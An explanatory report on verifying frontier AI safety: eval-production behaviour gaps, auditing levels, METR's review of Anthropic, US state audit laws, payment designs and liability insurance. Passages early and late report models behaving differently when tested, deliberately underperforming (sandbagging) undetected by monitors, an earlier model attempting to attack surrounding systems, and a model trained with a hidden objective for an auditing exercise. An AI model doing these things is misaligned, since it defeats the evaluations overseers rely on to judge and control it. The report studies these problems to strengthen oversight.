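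In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

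The two experiments may be compatible. Peralice added a line stating that the benchmark measured behaviour, which strongly hinted at the test's purpose. If so, a safety score depends partly on how well the model infers that purpose, and it can be too high or too low. For example, a model that interprets the test as one of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would heed in ordinary work.

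A related weakness of capability tests is that a model could deliberately do badly and so appear to be below a threshold. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed by researchers, could do this without its monitors detecting it. This weakens any argument that a model is safe because it scored poorly, though it doesn't show that Astra would do so on its own. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

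These doubts also affect decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, which rely partly on behavioural tests. In one set of tests, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task, while the previous model tried in 56% of cases. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised its system card to stress that an "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". If a model breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, there is still about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that 300 tests will reveal no violation, although a million real tasks would produce about 10,000. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is now in doubt.

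Developers can reduce their reliance on any one test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between tests and real use. Such comparisons can show which tests have been misleading, but a company gets data on public use only after it has decided to release the model.

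## Who should verify AI developers, and who should pay?

A company that writes its own safety thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results has a conflict of interest. An outside verifier would help, but Gujarat's pollution auditors and the credit rating agencies both became lenient when those they checked chose and paid them. The American states that passed laws on AI verification in 2026 have mostly left developers to choose and pay their own verifiers.

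### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, make the best-known case for private verifiers. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies such verifiers would oversee. They think current ways of governing AI have two deficits:

- **Technical deficit:** Legislators and officials can't turn broad aims into technical requirements quickly enough. AI systems can outperform the people who try to check them, and customers put them to uses that the designers never tested.
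- **Democratic deficit:** Governments therefore leave the details to industry bodies that set technical standards. But many of those details involve values, such as how much risk to the public is acceptable in return for faster innovation, and the public can't vote a standards committee out of office.

A regulatory market divides the work between government and private regulators:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in driverless cars.
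2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The private regulator writes rules, monitors its clients and penalises violations. A regulator of banks might build software that regularly samples their transactions.
5. The government audits the private regulators against the outcome it set.

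Elected officials decide what is good enough, and private regulators compete to find the best way to achieve it. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investment in new monitoring technology that they think governments are unlikely to build. They don't claim the model suits every problem.

Competition helps only if the government can tell a good private regulator from a lenient one. Suppose leniency would attract extra clients worth $2 million a year to a regulator whose licence is worth $50 million. Leniency pays if the government has less than a 4% chance each year of noticing it and withdrawing the licence. Officials who count fraudulent bank transactions every month would probably notice. Counting catastrophes would tell them much less, because several years without one are likely even under a lenient regulator. Officials would have to rely on a proxy, such as how many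 tests each regulator runs, and regulators could then compete to run many cheap tests.

### What could an auditor conclude?

Most current proposals give private bodies a narrower job. An independent verification organization (IVO) assesses an AI system or developer against set criteria but doesn't regulate the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of the most advanced ("frontier") systems verify developers' claims using secure access to confidential information, and examine the whole company as well as individual models. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that already assess AI systems and could gain business from its recommendations.

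The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much auditors have to take on trust:

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | A few weeks, with access to several versions of a model and limited internal information | They found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Any deliberate concealment, and abilities that only expert prompting brings out |
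| **AAL-2** | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and deeper access to models | They reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Secret training runs, and problems in areas they didn't sample |
| **AAL-3** | Several years, with continuous monitoring and full access to all models | The company has carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
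| **AAL-4** | Continuous checks of hardware and records, with unannounced inspections by separate teams | The company has kept to a limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion, and tampering by chip suppliers |

Each example conclusion covers a particular claim, and none states that a system is safe. The auditors would set conditions under which each conclusion expires, because a company may change its model within weeks.

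Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable. They modelled AAL-4 partly on arms-control treaty verification and suggested it might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

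### METR's verdict on Anthropic

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess, given in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

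METR was also not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk, so its agreement should provide only limited reassurance. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the risk is low, and a reviewer reaches that conclusion 95% of the time when it is true. If the reviewer also calls a high risk "low" 10% of the time, a verdict of "low" raises the reader's confidence to 97%. If that error rate is 70%, the same verdict raises the reader's confidence only to 84%.

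Agreement that depends on a model's limited abilities may also not hold for the next model. A government that wanted a yes or no from METR would have to decide for itself whether "probably low, for now" was good enough.

Confidential access to examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who saw only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. They can't examine the withheld examples, so they have to take METR's word about them.

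### The law at the end of 2026

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| **California SB 813** | Signed in September 2026 | Lets the state designate IVOs, which nobody has to use |
| **California AB 1405** | Signed in September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register from 2029 |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Signed in July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to commission a yearly audit from 2028 |
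| **Connecticut HB 5222** | Passed in May 2026 | Sets up a pilot with up to five IVOs |
| **Virginia HB 797** | Enacted in April 2026 | Orders a study of whether IVOs would be useful |
| **Federal FRONTIER AI Act** | Introduced in July 2026 | Would require an assessment by a licensed IVO every six months |

An early version of California's SB 813 would have let developers defend themselves against a lawsuit by showing that a state-approved private body had certified their model. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. The legislature passed the bill without the liability shield, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. In August, AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* had described the bill as offering a shield from liability and mistakenly reported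 that it "failed this session".

According to the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The law explicitly doesn't require developers to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". In a lawsuit, a court can consider an audit but doesn't have to treat it as decisive.

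California will therefore assess the verifiers without deciding what AI systems must achieve. An earlier version of SB 813, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, would have had a state commission publish minimum standards and more demanding safety standards. In the final version, applicants propose their own metrics and methods. The definition of a covered audit also narrowed, from checking whether an AI system met minimum requirements for matters such as safety and security to checking the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Michael Power warned about this kind of procedural audit.

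The companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars unregistered auditors from doing covered audits starting in 2029 and lets the public report misconduct. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have stopped them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the legislature removed that rule.

Illinois is the only state that requires audits. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the work. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

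But the audit mainly tests whether a developer has followed its own safety plan. Developers choose the capability thresholds in that plan and can change them if they publish a justification within 30 days, so an auditor could correctly report full compliance with a weak plan. A yearly audit may also come too late to affect a release. For example, OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first warning that it might be dangerous.

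The developer also decides what to remove from the published report, within limits such as protecting trade secrets and public safety. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. Officials may still receive a full copy, since the Act exempts any they hold from public-records requests. METR's experience suggests that the evidence a company removes may be less favourable than what it publishes. A first violation of the Act can cost up to $1 million and a repeat violation up to $3 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue.

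Connecticut's pilot is smaller, but a policy institute must evaluate it and make recommendations (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The pilot was first part of another bill, where its purpose was to test whether third parties could ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, 2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that verified companies can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Companies may therefore volunteer mainly when they expect to pass, which would make the pilot's results look better than those of a compulsory scheme.

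In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would go further than any state has. The Department of Commerce would license IVOs, and the largest frontier developers would have to hire one to check how they manage catastrophic risks. The IVOs would report to federal officials, according to AI Frontiers, but developers would still choose which one to hire.

Anthropic has circulated a weaker bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which Kalkar and colleagues describe as one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and said it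 would rewrite it.

The draft would place the burden of proof on the government, whereas a drug company has to prove its case before it can sell a new drug. A high burden protects developers from officials acting on vague suspicion. But even with access to confidential material, METR could not confidently establish how large the risk was in either direction. If evidence usually remains that uncertain, a government could rarely prove imminent danger before the harm occurred.

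### Access without independence

Independent evaluators often know too little about what happens inside a company. Kalkar and colleagues describe reports that developers have restricted access to models and allowed very little time for testing. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to address this by embedding evaluators in their offices and giving them privileges like those of employees. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice.

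An embedded evaluator can see documents, talk to engineers and learn about a new model before its release. But the evaluator works every day beside the people under review, and the company can end the arrangement. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing results have already begun. They also cite researchers who worry that evaluators and developers move in the same social circles and think about risk the same way, so both may overlook the same problem.

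Financial auditors also work in their clients' offices, so being on site does not necessarily make a check worthless. Its value depends on whether someone other than the company can guarantee the evaluator's access and publish the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a neutral authority settle disputes over access. An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not get a better result by hiding documents.

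Outsiders also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

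The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company needs to protect information that could help attackers, and an evaluator needs candid answers from the company's staff. If the rules on what employees may tell an evaluator are unclear, employees are safest saying little. A written agreement made before the evaluation, with a neutral person to rule on difficult cases, would protect both sides better than an investigation afterwards.

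### Four ways to pay

| Design | Who provides the money | Who chooses the verifier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer pays** | Developer | Developer | The verifier wants to be hired again |
| **Pooled levy** | Developers, through a compulsory fee | Manager of a separate fund | The industry may put pressure on the fund's manager |
| **Public body** | Taxpayers or fee-payers | Government | Budgets, salaries and political priorities limit the work |
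| **Mandatory insurance** | Developer, through premiums | Insurer | The insurer's losses stop at the policy limit |

Donations can also fund some verification. As of 2025, METR took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free model access and computing credits. Relying on donations avoids one conflict of interest, but donors may stop giving, and a nonprofit without legal powers can examine only what a company agrees to show it.

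Illinois and California both try to stop developers' payments from biasing auditors by banning fees that depend on the result. The ban doesn't remove the strongest incentive to please a developer, which is the chance of winning next year's contract. Auditors would find it hard to reduce their dependence on each developer by taking on more clients, because there are few frontier developers. If five of them commission audits of equal size, an auditor that works for all five still gets 20% of its audit income from each.

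Kalkar and colleagues prefer a pooled levy. Developers would pay a compulsory fee in advance, based on how much work their systems require. A public or independent body would decide which IVOs were qualified, and a separate fund would assign and pay one of them. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

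This design contains most of what researchers tested in Gujarat: a central fund, an auditor the company can't choose, and repeat checks. It omits the accuracy bonus, and the fund would use judgement to select evaluators and wouldn't have to use a lottery. The cost should be manageable. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer that Illinois requires to hire an auditor, and continuous monitoring at $5 million a year would cost 1%.

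Kalkar and colleagues point to two American precedents, neither of which matches their proposal exactly. Public companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but the board inspects accounting firms, and companies still choose which firm audits them. Drug makers have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and the FDA decides whether to approve their drugs. But Congress tied those fees to review deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found more safety problems among drugs approved shortly before a deadline, though the agency disputed their analysis.

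A government could also do the testing itself, as the UK AI Security Institute does for some models before release. Its work weakens the argument that only private firms can develop the necessary methods. But the institute relies on developers' cooperation for access, and governments often struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore consider placing oversight of IVOs outside government, where elections and budget cuts would disrupt it less. That would also make it harder for voters to hold the overseers accountable.

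### Can insurers price a catastrophe?

AI Frontiers argues that governments should instead require developers to buy liability insurance, because insurers would then risk their own money on their assessments. An auditor who approves a dangerous model may lose some reputation, but an insurer would have to pay for the damage.

The basic premium for a harm is the chance that it happens multiplied by the amount the insurer would pay, plus a margin for costs and profit. If better safeguards would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim from 2% to 1%, the expected claim would fall from $20 million a year to $10 million, and the insurer could offer a discount of up to $10 million. The insurer would also have good reason to spend $1 million on an audit to confirm that the safeguards exist. The developer ultimately pays for the audit, but the insurer chooses the auditor and wants an accurate answer.

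Insurers have worked this way before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, insured boilers and sent its own engineers to inspect them. Nineteenth-century boilers exploded often enough for the company to learn which faults were dangerous.

AI catastrophes may be too rare for insurers to set premiums from past losses. If the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster is 1 in 100, the basic premium is $10 million, and if it is 1 in 1,000, the premium is $1 million. Ten years without a disaster would hardly help an insurer tell which premium is right. An insurer that sets its premium too low may also look very profitable for years and take customers from more careful competitors.

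Before 2008, AIG sold protection on mortgage-based securities through credit default swaps. Having capital at stake did not prevent it from seriously underestimating how many of those securities could lose value together. AI insurers could face the same problem, because thousands of companies may use the same flawed model.

The insurer's incentive also stops at the policy limit. If a disaster would cause $20 billion of harm and the policy covers $1 billion, the basic premium reflects only 5% of the expected damage. A higher limit doesn't help if a claim would bankrupt the insurer or if the government would rescue the insurer.

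When insurers can't estimate a risk, they may decline to cover it. Many stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share future losses. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If insurance were compulsory and no insurer offered it, the requirement would effectively ban frontier AI, and legislators would probably face strong pressure to lower the required coverage or provide public money.

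Supporters can reply that insurers already use computer models to cover hurricanes and other disasters. They can also argue that an inaccurate premium can still be useful, because a discount for better safeguards rewards the developers that adopt them even if the insurer overestimates everyone's risk. This is a good answer if the insurer can tell which safeguards work. Hurricane models draw on many decades of storm records, but AI systems change every few months, and the tests of their safeguards are becoming harder to interpret.

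Since 1957, US law has required nuclear reactor operators to carry private insurance, and since 1975 it has also required all of them to contribute if an accident at any one plant costs more than that insurance covers. The insurance and contributions now provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about costs beyond that. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But the nuclear industry also has a public regulator that can shut reactors down, so it is poor evidence that insurance could replace a regulator.

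Insurance seems best suited to harms that are frequent enough for insurers to price, such as software errors that cost customers money. For catastrophes, insurers could pay for some inspections and compensate some victims, but a public body would still have to set the minimum standard.

### Which lessons do the proposals leave out?

The most important lesson from markets is that competition gives buyers what they want, and a developer who has to buy an audit may want an easy one. Illinois, the FRONTIER AI Act and Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets all let developers choose among verifiers, though Hadfield and Clark at least expect the government to audit the private regulators. Insurance does the most to change the verifier's incentives, but the insurer doesn't pay for losses above the policy limit, much as the company dredging sand didn't pay for the flood damage.

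A different lesson from democratic institutions is that people affected by a decision should be able to remove whoever makes it. A verifier can estimate a risk, but how much risk the public should accept is a political question. Hadfield and Clark leave that question to elected governments. Illinois lets each developer set its own thresholds, and California's working groups on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, in which 70% of Americans called IVOs an important first step. But support for independent checks doesn't show how much risk people would accept.

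The state laws make the least use of what scientists have learned about checking each other's work. Kalkar and colleagues propose that IVOs record their plans before testing begins, as researchers do for Registered Reports, and that a reserve fund pay for repeat tests. They also suggest giving evaluators simulated cases without telling them which are simulated. SB 813 and the Illinois audit rules require none of these measures.

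Planted faults can show whether verifiers are able to find problems. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. Four teams are too few to establish a success rate, but a state could run the same kind of test on every organisation that applies to become an IVO.
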